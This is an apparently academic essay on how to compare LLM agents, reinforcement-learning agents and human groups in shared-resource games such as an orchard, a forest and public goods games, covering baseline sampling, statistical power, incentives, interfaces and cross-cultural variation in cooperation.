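In the 2024 experiments, agents trained by reinforcement learning generally outscored LLM agents when apples vanished, but not when greedy bots entered. Part of this reversal may come from how the two kinds of agent play. The trained agents all move at once, one step at a time. The LLM agents take turns, and a round ends when each has carried out its plan. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues matched a shock at step 250 with a shock at round 25, which implies about ten steps to a round. They let the bots stay for 25, 50 or 75 steps with the trained agents and for 5, 10 or 15 rounds with the LLM agents. At that rate, the bots stayed twice as long with the LLM agents, although the bots moved only half the time in those runs.

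If the bots moved at every step in the runs with trained agents, both populations faced about the same number of bot moves, but the LLM agents had twice as long to respond to them and the apples had twice as long to regrow. This extra time could account for some of the LLM agents' advantage.

The researchers infer that the LLM agents adapted because the slope of their apple curve changed after the bots left, while the slope of the trained agents' curve did not. But the slope would also change if the remaining agents carried on as before, because there would be two fewer harvesters. Comparing how many apples each remaining agent picked per step before and after the bots left would distinguish between the two explanations.

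Other work suggests that such reversals are common. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that resilience to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to others. Teams that coped with random errors in everyone's actions could fail when a single member received faulty observations. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), an analysis of how engineers measure resilience, explains that a performance curve records the outcome of only one event, so an analyst needs curves from a range of events to learn about the underlying capacity. The human comparison has nine scenarios, but they all use the same kind of shock.

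### Cooperation, restraint or skill?

An orchard can stay full for reasons other than cooperation, such as poor harvesting skill. At the start of training, Perolat and colleagues' agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they came across, and the stock stayed healthy throughout each episode. After about 900 episodes, the agents harvested well enough to strip the map about halfway through an episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

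Random play doesn't always preserve a commons. In the larger of the two orchards that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used in 2026, random agents took a last apple in all 50 episodes and had an average resilience score of only 0.27. Since the effect of clumsiness depends on the map, each orchard needs its own test with random players, which the comparison of people with GPT-4 agents didn't include.

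Agents can also score highly by being too cautious. Some of the reward functions that the team tried in 2026 produced agents with high resilience scores that ate very little. A designer who maximised only the score could therefore end up with agents that barely use the resource. The researchers selected agents for a large harvest, few last apples taken and consistent results, as well as for resilience.

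The score was also less sensitive than simpler measures. In the larger orchard, agents with the new reward averaged 0.889 and agents with the usual reward averaged 0.814, but the difference was not statistically significant. Episodes did last significantly longer with the new reward, averaging 1,923 steps out of a possible 2,000, compared with 1,450 for the usual reward. The standard deviations of the resilience scores were 0.395 and 0.469. With that much variation, an experimenter would need roughly 500 episodes per condition to detect a difference of 0.075 reliably, and more than 30 to detect a difference of 0.3. People and GPT-4 agents may vary less than these agents did, but a handful of groups is still unlikely to be enough to detect small differences.

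Perolat and colleagues concluded in 2017 that no single number can describe a group in this game. They reported four measures: the total harvest, its equality, the average time at which players collect apples, and "peace", the number of players free to move rather than serving a time-out. The timing measure has an advantage over counting apples on trees because it excludes fruit that nobody ever eats. The peace measure would distinguish a group that protects its trees by agreement from one that does so by force.

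Several checks could show what causes a low score. The simplest is to put one agent in an orchard by itself. There is no dilemma without other players, and Perolat and colleagues found that a single trained agent learned to harvest sustainably. If GPT-4 strips the orchard even when alone, its problem is foresight or perception, and its score in the shared game is little evidence of its willingness to cooperate. Before each move, the experimenter could also ask the agent how many apples are left on the nearest tree and what will happen if it takes the last one. Wrong answers would suggest a problem with the written description or with the model's grasp of the rules.

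The effect of navigation skill on the score needs a separate check, because people have to steer for themselves, while agents like those of Mosquera and colleagues are steered by helper functions. Researchers could measure this effect with scripted players, such as a greedy one that moves perfectly and a restrained one that often takes wrong turns. If making the restrained player clumsier changes its score as much as making it greedy does, the score depends heavily on navigation skill.

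Separating cooperation from restraint requires a different design, in which each player has a private tree as well as access to shared ones. Sparing the last apple on a private tree is merely prudent because nobody else can take it, whereas a player who spares the last apple on a shared tree leaves it where others can pick it. An agent that spares only its private tree understands regrowth but either is unwilling to cooperate or doesn't trust the others to. An agent that strips both kinds of tree probably hasn't understood how the apples regrow.

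## What the human half of a comparison must contain

The claim that GPT-4 agents fall short of people in the orchard depends on the people's scores as much as on the agents'. A sound human baseline needs a stated target population and enough independent groups. People and agents also need equivalent conditions, comparable incentives and the same outcome measure. The published account has to show how the researchers ran the groups and how much the groups varied. The orchard experiment meets some of these requirements, but its main text gives too little information to judge the others.

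### Who the participants stand for

The target population is the set of people a claim is about. "People kept the orchard alive" could refer to engineering students in Bogotá, to Colombian adults or to everyone, and each reading needs a different sample. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues report that their engineering school's ethics committee approved the experiment in July 2025, but they don't say in the main text who the participants were or how the team recruited them. Regular video-game players would steer better than most people, and classmates might trust each other more than strangers would. Either could raise the human scores. Cooperation also varies between societies, so the choice of country could raise them too.

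*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The sample is meant to capture the full range of human ability among people with the knowledge adults usually gain from schooling.

That proposal covers what a system can do, and Burnell and colleagues leave its propensities, or what it tends to do, to separate work. Cooperation depends on both, so the proposal needs adapting. Excluding adults with less schooling is reasonable for a reasoning test, but it would leave out many of the people that a claim about human cooperativeness is meant to cover. A representative sample of individuals also doesn't guarantee representative groups. The experimenter still has to decide whether to group strangers, colleagues or friends, and that choice may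 matter more than the participants' age or education.

A narrow sample is sometimes the right one. For example, a firm deciding whether to hand its warehouse planning to agents should compare those agents with its own planners.

### Why the group is the unit of analysis

Because players in one orchard affect each other's harvests, the whole group provides only one observation. Several episodes by the same group are not fully independent either, because a group with one reckless member will probably do badly in most of them. If each group plays m episodes, the equivalent number of independent episodes is

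total episodes ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the within-group correlation. It is 0 if a group's episodes are no more alike than episodes from different groups, and 1 if a group always gets the same score. Suppose that nine groups of people play five episodes each and ρ is 0.6. The 45 episodes then carry as much information as 45 ÷ 3.4, or about 13, independent ones.

| Design, with ρ = 0.6 | Episodes | Equivalent independent episodes |
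|---|---|---|
| 9 groups, 5 episodes each | 45 | 13.2 |
| 9 groups, 20 episodes each | 180 | 14.5 |
| 18 groups, 5 episodes each | 90 | 26.5 |
| 45 groups, 1 episode each | 45 | 45 |

Quadrupling the number of episodes adds almost no information, and nine groups could never provide more than 15 independent episodes would, however long they played. Only recruiting more groups would raise that limit.

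Ignoring the correlation within groups makes results look more precise than they are. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, treating the 45 episodes as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06. Averaging each group's five scores and analysing the nine averages accounts for the correlation and gives about ±0.13.

Repeated play is more useful for comparing scenarios. A group's lasting strengths and weaknesses affect both its E1 and E9 scores, so they largely cancel out when the analyst subtracts one from the other. A few groups that play many scenarios in varied orders can therefore show how shocks change people's behaviour, but they give a poor estimate of how people in general compare with agents.

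In the orchard, the five baseline episodes in each condition may have come from five groups or from one. If one group of people played all five, the episodes would provide only as much information as 1.5 independent episodes at the correlation assumed above. If some people played both with and without messages, those two conditions would not be independent.

For the agents, a run from E1 to E9 with stored memories is also one observation, and the next observation starts when the researchers clear the memory. But more runs only make the average for that one agent more precise, whereas each new group of people adds to what researchers know about the human population.

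When people do a task alone, each person counts as one independent observation, however many decisions they make. *Outraged AI* compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 LLM agents in third-party punishment, where an observer can pay to penalise someone else's unfair behaviour. The comparison covers 796,100 decisions, or about 150 per participant, but the human sample size is still 1,159.

Group experiments rarely reach such numbers because each observation takes several people. *A Generative Port of Mars*, by Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, notes that research on dilemmas in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared disaster often needs large experiments. It is hard to guarantee enough participants and enough social variety among them, so the paper explores replacing them with language models. Simulated people might help to plan an experiment, but they can't serve as the human baseline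 for an LLM agent, because that would compare models with models.

### Instructions, practice and incentives

Before each session in the orchard, the researchers told people to collect as many apples as possible. They also explained that regrowth depended on the apples left on a tree, and that taking a tree's last apple would make the tree disappear. Sparing last apples most clearly separated people from GPT-4, so it matters a great deal whether the agents received the same warning. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues state that the rules were consistent across conditions, but they put the details of the agents' prompts in a supplementary file.

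People and agents may not understand the same instructions equally well. Before the first episode, experimenters could give every player a short quiz on what happens when a tree loses its last apple. They would then have to apply the same rule to people and agents who fail. If they exclude people who fail but keep agents that fail, they raise the human average by selection.

The people and the agents practised on the same nine scenarios, but the main text mentions a debriefing after each scenario only for the agents. Half of the agents' 20 reflection questions were about what had just happened. The debriefings should have helped the agents, so they can't explain why people did better. Training can't equalise the experience that players bring with them. People have spent years steering things on screens and sharing food, and GPT-4 has processed a vast amount of text about the tragedy of the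 commons. Experimenters can at least report first attempts separately from later ones.

Incentives are harder to match because nobody can pay a model. Its goal comes only from the prompt, while people may play for money, for fun or to impress the experimenter. In the orchard, how strong the dilemma was for people depends on how they were paid, which the main text doesn't report. If they received a flat fee, they lost only a point by sparing an apple. If the team paid everyone according to the group's total harvest, the dilemma largely disappeared, because each player earned more when the group harvested more.

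A practical solution is to vary the stakes for both people and agents. Some groups of people could earn money for each apple they pick, and others a flat fee. Some agents could get a strong instruction to maximise their own harvest, and others a weak one. If people still conserve more apples than agents do in every combination, differences in motivation probably don't explain the gap.

In the orchard, the researchers measured outcomes for both populations with the same four indicators and the same baseline. The analysis of messages is less reliable because speakers chose the category of each message themselves, and people did so by pressing a key while they were playing. The first key, Q, stood for "information", the most common category, and some people may have pressed it out of convenience. The comparison would be fairer if independent coders categorised the messages from transcripts without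 knowing who had spoken.

### Identical inputs or equally usable ones

"The same conditions" can mean that people and models receive identical inputs, or that each receives inputs it can use equally well. Burnell and colleagues recommend identical instructions, response formats and access to tools. This works well for a written test, but in the orchard it would require people to read dozens of sentences full of coordinates before every move. They would probably play worse, but that would not mean they had become less cooperative.

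Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A child who knows how to share may still give a selfish answer if they misunderstand a question about sharing. Similarly, a model that receives a confusing description of a tree may perform worse than its underlying ability would allow.

Test conditions can make a large difference to human scores. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 participants questions about pictures from ten benchmarks. Participants saw each picture for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and the question came either before the picture or only after it. In the main online study, their accuracy was 67% with the brief view and the question afterwards, and 81% with the question first and unlimited viewing. Of 20 models, 13 beat people under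 the first condition and only 6 under the second, so whether seven of the models looked better or worse than people depended on the viewing conditions.

More time didn't remove every obstacle. On one question about a detailed image, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly, but no more than two of five people did under any condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that small targets in large images may be impossible to make out on a screen of fixed size. They recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the human score "display-limited". GPT-4's score in the orchard may likewise have been limited by the description it was given.

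Experimenters could ask players how many apples are left on a tree, both to check the agents' perception and to help equalise the two interfaces. Before the game starts, they could improve the picture or the description until people and agents answer equally well. They could also have some people play from text and some agents play from pictures, which current models can do. If people conserve more fruit than agents in both formats, the interface is a poor explanation for the gap.

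The right standard depends on the claim. Anyone deploying an agent should test it with the inputs it will have in deployment, because an agent that misreads its surroundings can ruin a commons even if it intends to cooperate. A claim that models are less willing than humans to cooperate requires a test in which both receive inputs they can use equally well.

### Spread between groups and full reporting

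An average score of 0.8 could mean that every group scored 0.8, or that four groups in five scored 1 and the fifth scored 0. The second population is much more dangerous to put in charge of a commons, and readers can tell the two apart only if they have a measure of spread or the individual scores.

In the orchard article, the resilience heatmaps give a single value for each scenario. The charts of apples, trees, equality and satiation include standard deviations, but these describe variation across the nine scenarios. They don't show how much groups of people differed within the same scenario, which a reader needs to know to judge the gap between humans and LLM agents.

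Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms. For a shared orchard, this would be the percentage of human groups. If an agent group scores below all nine human groups in a test, then at 95% confidence up to 28% of all human groups could still score as low as the agents. With n human groups, all above the agents, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so it falls to about 10% with 30 groups. A high percentile also means something different for cooperation than for arithmetic, because a group that leaves more fruit than 99% of human groups may be harvesting too little.

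Poor reporting of human baselines is common. Kang and colleagues audited the papers behind 101 visual question-answering benchmarks and found that 49 included a human baseline. Of those, 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without such details, readers can't reconstruct the test conditions, which can determine whether a model appears to beat people. As Kang and colleagues point out, the missing details don't prove that the studies were careless.

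A reporting standard already exists that covers most of what is missing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed a checklist with 23 experts for companies that publish tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. It concerns how developers report a test, not how good the test is. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the items to suit other fields, and they fit the orchard well:

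| What STREAM asks for | What the orchard article's main text gives |
|---|---|
| Human sample and recruitment | Neither |
| Human performance statistics | Scores by scenario, without the spread between groups |
| Differences between the human and AI tests | The main ones, such as pictures against text and speech against writing |
| How the researchers elicited human performance | Instructions and controls, but not payment |
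| Exact model version | "GPT-4" |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | Five baseline episodes per condition, but no number for episodes with shocks |

Large companies' reports have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the checklist. Example test questions and detailed accounts of how the developers had prompted the models were among the weaker areas across the industry.

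### Borrowed baselines and the training data

Comparing new agents with published human results is less expensive than recruiting people, and decades of cooperation experiments offer far larger samples than one laboratory could collect. However, the agents' test may not reproduce the instructions, payments and interface of the original experiment. The published results may also have been in the models' training data. A model trained on many descriptions of a famous experiment could reproduce the typical human choice without any of the reasoning or motives that led people to it.

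In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their framework, ProSim, to give each LLM agent a personal profile and ask how willing it would be to volunteer, donate, recycle or help in other everyday situations. A second task was on punishment. According to the methods, the team recruited 104 people online for both tasks, a more expensive option than reusing existing data, and gave them the same prompts and response formats as the agents. The introduction refers to "a comparable human dataset" for the punishment task, which could wrongly suggest that the data were borrowed.

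People's willingness to help averaged 4.23 on a seven-point scale. GPT-3.5 scored higher, at 4.88, and GPT-4o came close, at 4.13. An earlier version, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), had only 54 human participants and allowed more randomness in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 also scored above people in that version, and the other four models scored below them, so the overall order doesn't seem to depend on sample size.

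It is less clear which populations the people and agents represented. The team drew the agents' ages, education and incomes from Chinese national statistics, with only 24% educated to college level in the 2025 version. The human participants in 2026 were online volunteers with an average age of 32. A difference between the agents' and humans' average results could therefore come from comparing a simulated national population with a younger sample of real people recruited online. Since participants completed personality questionnaires anyway, the researchers could have built an agent from each person's answers and compared each person with their matching agent.

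The scale also measures stated intentions. A respondent, human or model, can answer that they would give up a weekend to volunteer without having to do so.

The punishment task comes closer to measuring action. In each of 60 rounds, one player splits $30 with another, and the participant either accepts the split and earns $10 or pays part of that sum to wipe out the first player's earnings. People punished less as splits became fairer and as punishment became more expensive. The GPT models followed a similar pattern, although they punished very unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the cost. It is unclear from the 2026 article whether the human participants received the money they kept. If the dollars were imaginary, people and models faced the same task, but it didn't measure costly punishment in either group.

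Collecting new human data keeps those results out of a model's training, but it doesn't make the game new. The punishment task follows a well-known experiment from 2004, and the 2025 instructions also imply that an equal split is the fair one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' choices might reflect surface patterns from training data. Burnell and colleagues recommend private, held-out tasks for this reason. An easier check is to change the amounts and cover story of a familiar game and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

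Familiarity with the orchard game is less of a threat to its main result. The game had been public for years and its lesson is well known, yet GPT-4 still stripped the trees. Any knowledge of the game from training would more likely have raised the agents' scores than lowered them.

### Other yardsticks than people

People may be the wrong standard altogether. Human groups have destroyed fisheries and forests, so an agent that matches them could still manage a shared resource poorly. Two common theoretical alternatives are a planner's optimum, which is the best total that a single decision-maker could achieve by controlling everyone, and a self-interested equilibrium, which is the result when each player does the best it can for itself, given what the others do.

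For the tree with three harvesters, who can each take one or two apples a day, the optimum is 21 apples over the season and the equilibrium is 12. A group with one greedy member collects 16, so it gains four of the nine extra apples possible through cooperation, or 44%. This scale needs no human participants and doesn't vary between countries. But a firm can't use it to learn whether replacing its staff with agents would make things better or worse, and both ends of the scale are harder to calculate for a large orchard with random regrowth.

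*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) used all three kinds of reference in one game, InvestESG. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on slowing climate change, which reduces the risk of disasters that hurt every company. Investors then choose which companies to fund and can consider each company's environmental record. Each game lasted ten rounds, each representing a decade.

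The researchers built the self-interested reference by training three companies and five investors with reinforcement learning, each to maximise its own return. They built the planner reference by training a single company that held all the capital. The human reference was three people who played one game.

Companies run by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini spent more on the climate than either trained reference, including the planner. Poor arithmetic probably explains some of this apparent generosity, because spending fell when the researchers gave the models a table of costs and benefits. It also fell when they removed all mention of climate from the prompts, which had originally called each agent its company's "Chief Sustainability Officer", a title that may have encouraged spending. Neither change brought spending down to the planner's level. Without the planner, the researchers could not have seen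 that the models were overspending, and might have counted all of it as cooperation.

The two trained references also have weaknesses. The planner's version of the game had no investors, so it lacked one selfish reason to spend on the climate, which is to attract funds. The self-interested companies had trained investors, while the LLM companies had LLM investors, which may have rewarded green spending more generously. This concern is supported by a further test in which the investors were given motives in proportion to a survey of real investors, about half of whom saw no reason to invest for environmental or social goals. Companies then cut their climate spending, and with GPT-4.1 it fell below the level of the self-interested reference. Training selfish companies against the same LLM investors would show how much of the original spending was cooperative.

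The human result is the weakest of the three. The participants seemed to overspend as the models did, and the researchers conclude that LLM agents resemble people more than they resemble trained agents. But the three participants played in a single game, so they provide only one independent observation. All three had higher education and good numerical skills, and the investors they faced followed a recording of LLM investors. The researchers tested the participants' understanding before and after the game, which is good practice. They describe this part of the study as preliminary, but the abstract makes the bolder claim that LLM agents "naturally reproduce human-like cooperative tendencies".

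The choice of benchmark also affects how to interpret what happened when the LLM companies could talk. They used much of the conversation to form alliances, sometimes proposing that nobody spend anything, and climate spending dropped. This looks like collusion against the public good when compared with their earlier behaviour, but they had been spending too much by the planner's standard, so the drop moved them towards the efficient level.

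Even a theoretical benchmark depends on the game's settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which individual and collective interests in InvestESG diverge. Outside those conditions the game is not a social dilemma, so climate spending can't measure cooperation.

A different objection is that people and agents will often work together, so testing them separately measures the wrong thing. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should focus on how well people perform with AI, and that contests between the two steer developers towards replacing workers. They cite earlier research in which making an AI more accurate on its own could reduce the team's performance, because people found the AI harder to predict. They would keep solo tests as a cheap first screen,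 use simulated partners during development, and save tests with real people for systems close to deployment. The main difficulty is cost. They also accept that simulated partners probably show less fatigue, bias and variety than real people.

In a mixed test in the orchard, experimenters could replace one person in each group with a GPT-4 agent and measure the change in the harvest and in the number of surviving trees. They would also see whether people restrain an agent that over-harvests or start to copy it. They would still need all-human groups to tell whether the agent had helped or done damage.

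## How human cooperation changes with the game and the country

A human baseline describes one population in one game, however well researchers recruit people and report their scores. The people in the orchard game left fruit on the trees, but in a virtual forest that posed a similar dilemma, nearly half of the human groups ruined the resource or were on course to do so.

### A forest that most groups overused

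In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues, 2020), groups of six logged a virtual forest for 50 rounds, each representing a year. In every round, each player chose how many days a week to spend logging. The players were 96 undergraduates in Xi'an, China (16 groups), and 90 members of the general public in Zaragoza, Spain (15 groups). They didn't know who else was in their group or how many rounds there would be. On screen, they saw the state of the forest, their own effort, harvest and profit, and the averages for the others.

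The forest starts with 400 trees. New trees grow in empty patches, so regrowth speeds up as loggers thin the forest. But if the stock falls below 100 trees, regrowth stops for good. Above that threshold, with R trees, M patches and growth rate g, the forest changes at the rate

g × (M − R) − trees cut

Logging costs money, and trees take longer to find in a thin forest, so beyond a certain point logging harder earns less. Steady profit is highest when the forest holds about 151 trees. Jusup and colleagues call this the maximum sustainable yield, although their derivation maximises profit. The largest steady timber harvest would come from a stock just above 100 trees. Players knew roughly how a forest behaves, but not the best stock or the exact threshold.

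Only one group in each city finished within 10% of 151 trees, and no group finished above that range.

| State of the forest | Xi'an | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the optimum | 1 | 1 |
| Overused but stable | 7 | 7 |
| Overused and still shrinking at round 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Below the point of no recovery | 1 | 7 |

(The published counts leave out one of the Chinese groups.)

The stable groups did better than the word "overused" suggests. They kept between 100 and 136 trees, and if a full forest was 400 trees, their steady earnings under the profit formula were only 1% to 17% below the maximum. The groups that really failed were the 14 in the last two rows.

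Whether the two cities differ depends on when the game stops. At round 50, seven Spanish groups had passed the point of no recovery, compared with one Chinese group. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 2% of the time. Jusup and colleagues instead stress that in a longer game six more Chinese groups would probably have crossed the threshold, making seven in each city. Even a lasting difference would be hard to attribute to nationality, because only one sample consisted of students.

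The mix of people in a group also seems to matter. Jusup and colleagues sorted players by their effort and profit. About a quarter were "aggressive" and logged over 80% more than the ideal amount, while about a tenth were "timid", starting at 60% of the ideal and cutting back as the forest shrank. The two groups that reached the optimum each had about one aggressive and two timid members. If one person in ten is timid, a random group of six has only an 11% chance of including two or more. A researcher who tests just a few human groups could easily miss such a group, or include one and overestimate how well people do in general. But two successful groups are too few to establish the right mix, and because players were sorted partly by how much they logged, the link between player type and the shrinking forest is partly circular.

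A player's past effort predicted their next choice much better than the state of the forest did. Jusup and colleagues call this inertia. Some of this inertia may come from the software, which repeated a player's previous choice if they didn't respond within 30 seconds. This happened in 14.3% of decisions in China and 4.5% in Spain.

### Why the orchard survived and many forests didn't

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers defined success. In the forest game, 23 of the 31 forests were still above the threshold at the end. In the long version of the orchard game, people let the apples fall to a quarter of capacity and lost about 40% of the trees. That might count as overuse by the forest game's standard, but nobody has published an optimal stock for the orchard.

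The design of the games probably explains much of the rest. Orchard players knew from the instructions that taking a tree's last apple would kill it, and they could see which apple was the last. Forest players could see the trees but had to guess how many were too few.

The orchard is also more forgiving than the forest. Its six trees die one at a time, so a group that loses one can learn from the mistake and save the others, whereas the whole forest stops growing back once it thins past a single threshold. Orchard players also get a warning, because apples grow back more slowly as a tree empties, while the forest grows back faster as it thins until it reaches the threshold.

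The pace of the game and players' ability to stop one another may matter too. An orchard player picks one apple at a time and can change course at once. In the forest, six people each commit to a year of logging before they see what the others have done, so together they can log too much. They also have no way to stop an aggressive logger, whereas people in the orchard may have kept the greedy bot away from the apples. Communication is a weaker explanation, because orchard groups that couldn't talk did nearly as well as those that could.

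The payment scheme may have made the forest dilemma harsher. For each session, Jusup and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the players in proportion to their profits. The players would have shared the same total whether every group in the session saved its forest or every group ruined it. They knew that their pay depended on profit, but the article doesn't report whether they knew that the total was fixed.

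Researchers could test the most plausible of these explanations by telling half of the forest groups where the threshold is. The comparison with AI depends heavily on the choice of game. If Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had used the forest game, GPT-4 agents that destroyed the forest would have done no worse than many human groups.

### The same game in sixteen cities

To compare populations, researchers have to keep the game the same. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Students played in groups of four with 20 tokens each per round, and each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if no one contributed.

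The groups played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment. In that version, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay one token to deduct three from another member. Members stayed anonymous, and nobody learned who had punished them.

Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens (about 25% of the endowment) in the least cooperative city to 11.5 tokens (about 58%) in the most cooperative. With punishment, they ranged from 29% to 90%. Allowing punishment therefore nearly doubled the gap between the top and bottom cities, from 33 to 61 percentage points. A group of LLM agents that contributed 60% with punishment would be about 30 points below students in the top city and about 30 points above those in the bottom city.

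Most of the added difference seems to come from what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in every city punished free riders, with only modest differences in severity, but in some cities they punished generous members just as harshly. Revenge is a likely motive, since across the whole sample people engaged in more antisocial punishment after being punished in the previous round.

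Where antisocial punishment was common, punishing free riders did little to raise their contributions. The correlation across the 16 cities was −0.87. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weaker, although a comparison of 16 cities can't show that either one causes it.

These were all students, but punishment also varies outside universities. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, studied 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. Their willingness to punish varied substantially, and people in several of the populations punished others for being too generous.

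### Attitudes, beliefs and a finding that didn't carry over

People may contribute little because they are unwilling to cooperate or because they expect others not to. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, distinguished between these causes among students in the US, the UK, Morocco and Turkey. The final analysis covers 360 people. They played the four-person game with the same 20 tokens and return of 0.4, but only once without punishment and once with it.

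Before the punishment version, each participant made an ordinary contribution. They also filled in a table of what they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20, and they guessed the others' actual average. The table measures attitude, and the guess measures belief. Someone who entered 5 tokens for an average of 10, and who guessed that the others would average 10, should contribute 5.

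| Average tokens out of 20 | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Expected from others without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 7.10 | 8.06 | 8.88 |
| UK | 7.88 | 10.39 | 8.72 |
| Morocco | 4.63 | 5.36 | 6.22 |
| Turkey | 5.65 | 5.47 | 8.38 |

In all four countries, the most common type was the conditional cooperator, who gives more when others do. Without punishment, differences in beliefs about what others would give accounted for 37% of the gap in contributions between the US and UK on one side and Morocco and Turkey on the other, and differences in attitude accounted for 14%. Weber and colleagues conclude that beliefs mostly drive the gap, but about half of it remains unexplained. Beliefs also explain the gap better for Morocco than for Turkey, where students expected nearly as much from others as Americans did but gave about 1.5 tokens less.

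The option to punish significantly raised contributions in the US and the UK, but not in Morocco or Turkey. Yet antisocial punishment was close to zero in both Morocco and Turkey, whereas Herrmann and colleagues had found plenty of it in Istanbul and in their two Arabic-speaking cities. One likely reason is that players who meet only once have no later round in which to take revenge. This can't be the whole explanation, because earlier one-shot experiments in Russia did find antisocial punishment. The newer study also used a weaker form of punishment, in which each token spent removed two tokens instead of three, and its Arabic-speaking students were in Morocco, not in Oman or Saudi Arabia.

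A country therefore doesn't have a fixed level of antisocial punishment that a researcher can use as a baseline, and the same caution applies to cooperation. However, Weber and colleagues' method could be useful for testing LLM agents. If an agent contributes little because it predicts that its partners will contribute nothing, a designer might fix the problem by giving it better information about them. That wouldn't help with an agent whose table shows that it would give nothing even to generous partners.

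### Sampling a whole space of games

Cooperation depends on both the game and the population, but changing one feature at a time reveals little about how features combine. For example, Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that Simon Gächter suspected experiments of ten rounds or fewer were too short to show the benefits of punishment. He had 207 people play a longer public goods game in groups of three, and punishment left groups better off in the long run. But this doesn't show whether a longer game would make punishment equally beneficial in a group of twenty, or in one whose members can chat. More than 2,500 papers have studied punishment in these games without settling when it helps, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026).

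Integrative experiment design takes a different approach. Researchers define a space of possible games, sample many points in it, and check whether a model fitted to some of the games can predict the results of others. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, applied it to 14 parameters. *Science* published the study in April 2026. The parameters included:

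- group size, from 2 to 20 players
- length, from 1 to 30 rounds
- whether players could chat
- whether they could contribute any amount, or only all or nothing
- whether their coins started in their own account (opt-in) or in the common fund (opt-out)
- whether they could punish one another, at what cost and with what effect

With only two values per parameter, 14 parameters give 16,384 combinations, far too many to run. The researchers therefore chose games with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly through a space. Random sampling leaves some regions crowded and others empty. In one dimension, a simple version of the sequence tries the middle of the range first, then the quarter points, then the eighths. A Sobol sequence also covers the space fairly well if the experiment stops early, as this one did when the budget ran out.

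The first wave covered 320 conditions, mostly in pairs that were identical except for whether players could punish. The researchers ran each condition about once. A single group gives little information about its own condition, but a model can estimate each parameter's effect by combining results from many different games. For the second wave, they drew 20 new settings at random and ran each with and without punishment, making 40 more conditions. They preregistered these conditions and kept 8 to 12 groups in each. Altogether, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions.

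### More contributions, less welfare

In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. To measure welfare, Alsobay and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, with no punishment or reward in either case:

(group earnings − earnings with no contributions) ÷ (earnings with full contributions − earnings with no contributions)

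In a game with four players, ten tokens each and a doubled pot, the group earns 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 80 if everyone contributes everything. If they contribute 80% of their tokens, they earn 72 and score 0.8. If they then spend four tokens on punishment, and each token takes three from the player punished, the group loses 16 tokens and its score falls to 0.4. The contribution rate is still 80%, so it does not reflect this loss.

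On average, punishment lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. In the second, welfare fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the uncertainty interval for the change just included zero. The effect varied widely between games. Welfare rose by 43% in the most favourable case, from 0.56 to 0.80, and fell by 44% in the least favourable, from 0.78 to 0.44.

Both figures come from the first wave, where the researchers had so few groups per condition that they had to pool similar games into 20 clusters. The second wave gives a more reliable range, from a 29% gain to a 44% loss. Even this range is probably too wide, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates are usually partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between games account for 37% of the variation among the second-wave results, which would make the spread of the true effects about 60% of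 the measured spread. Still, whether punishment helps or harms appears to depend on the game, so an experimenter who tested only one game could have reported either result.

### Predicting games that nobody had played

Alsobay and colleagues then trained five statistical models on the first wave. For each of the 20 new settings, each model received the game's parameters and the group earnings without punishment, and predicted the earnings with punishment. The researchers gave the same task to 500 laypeople and 53 academics.

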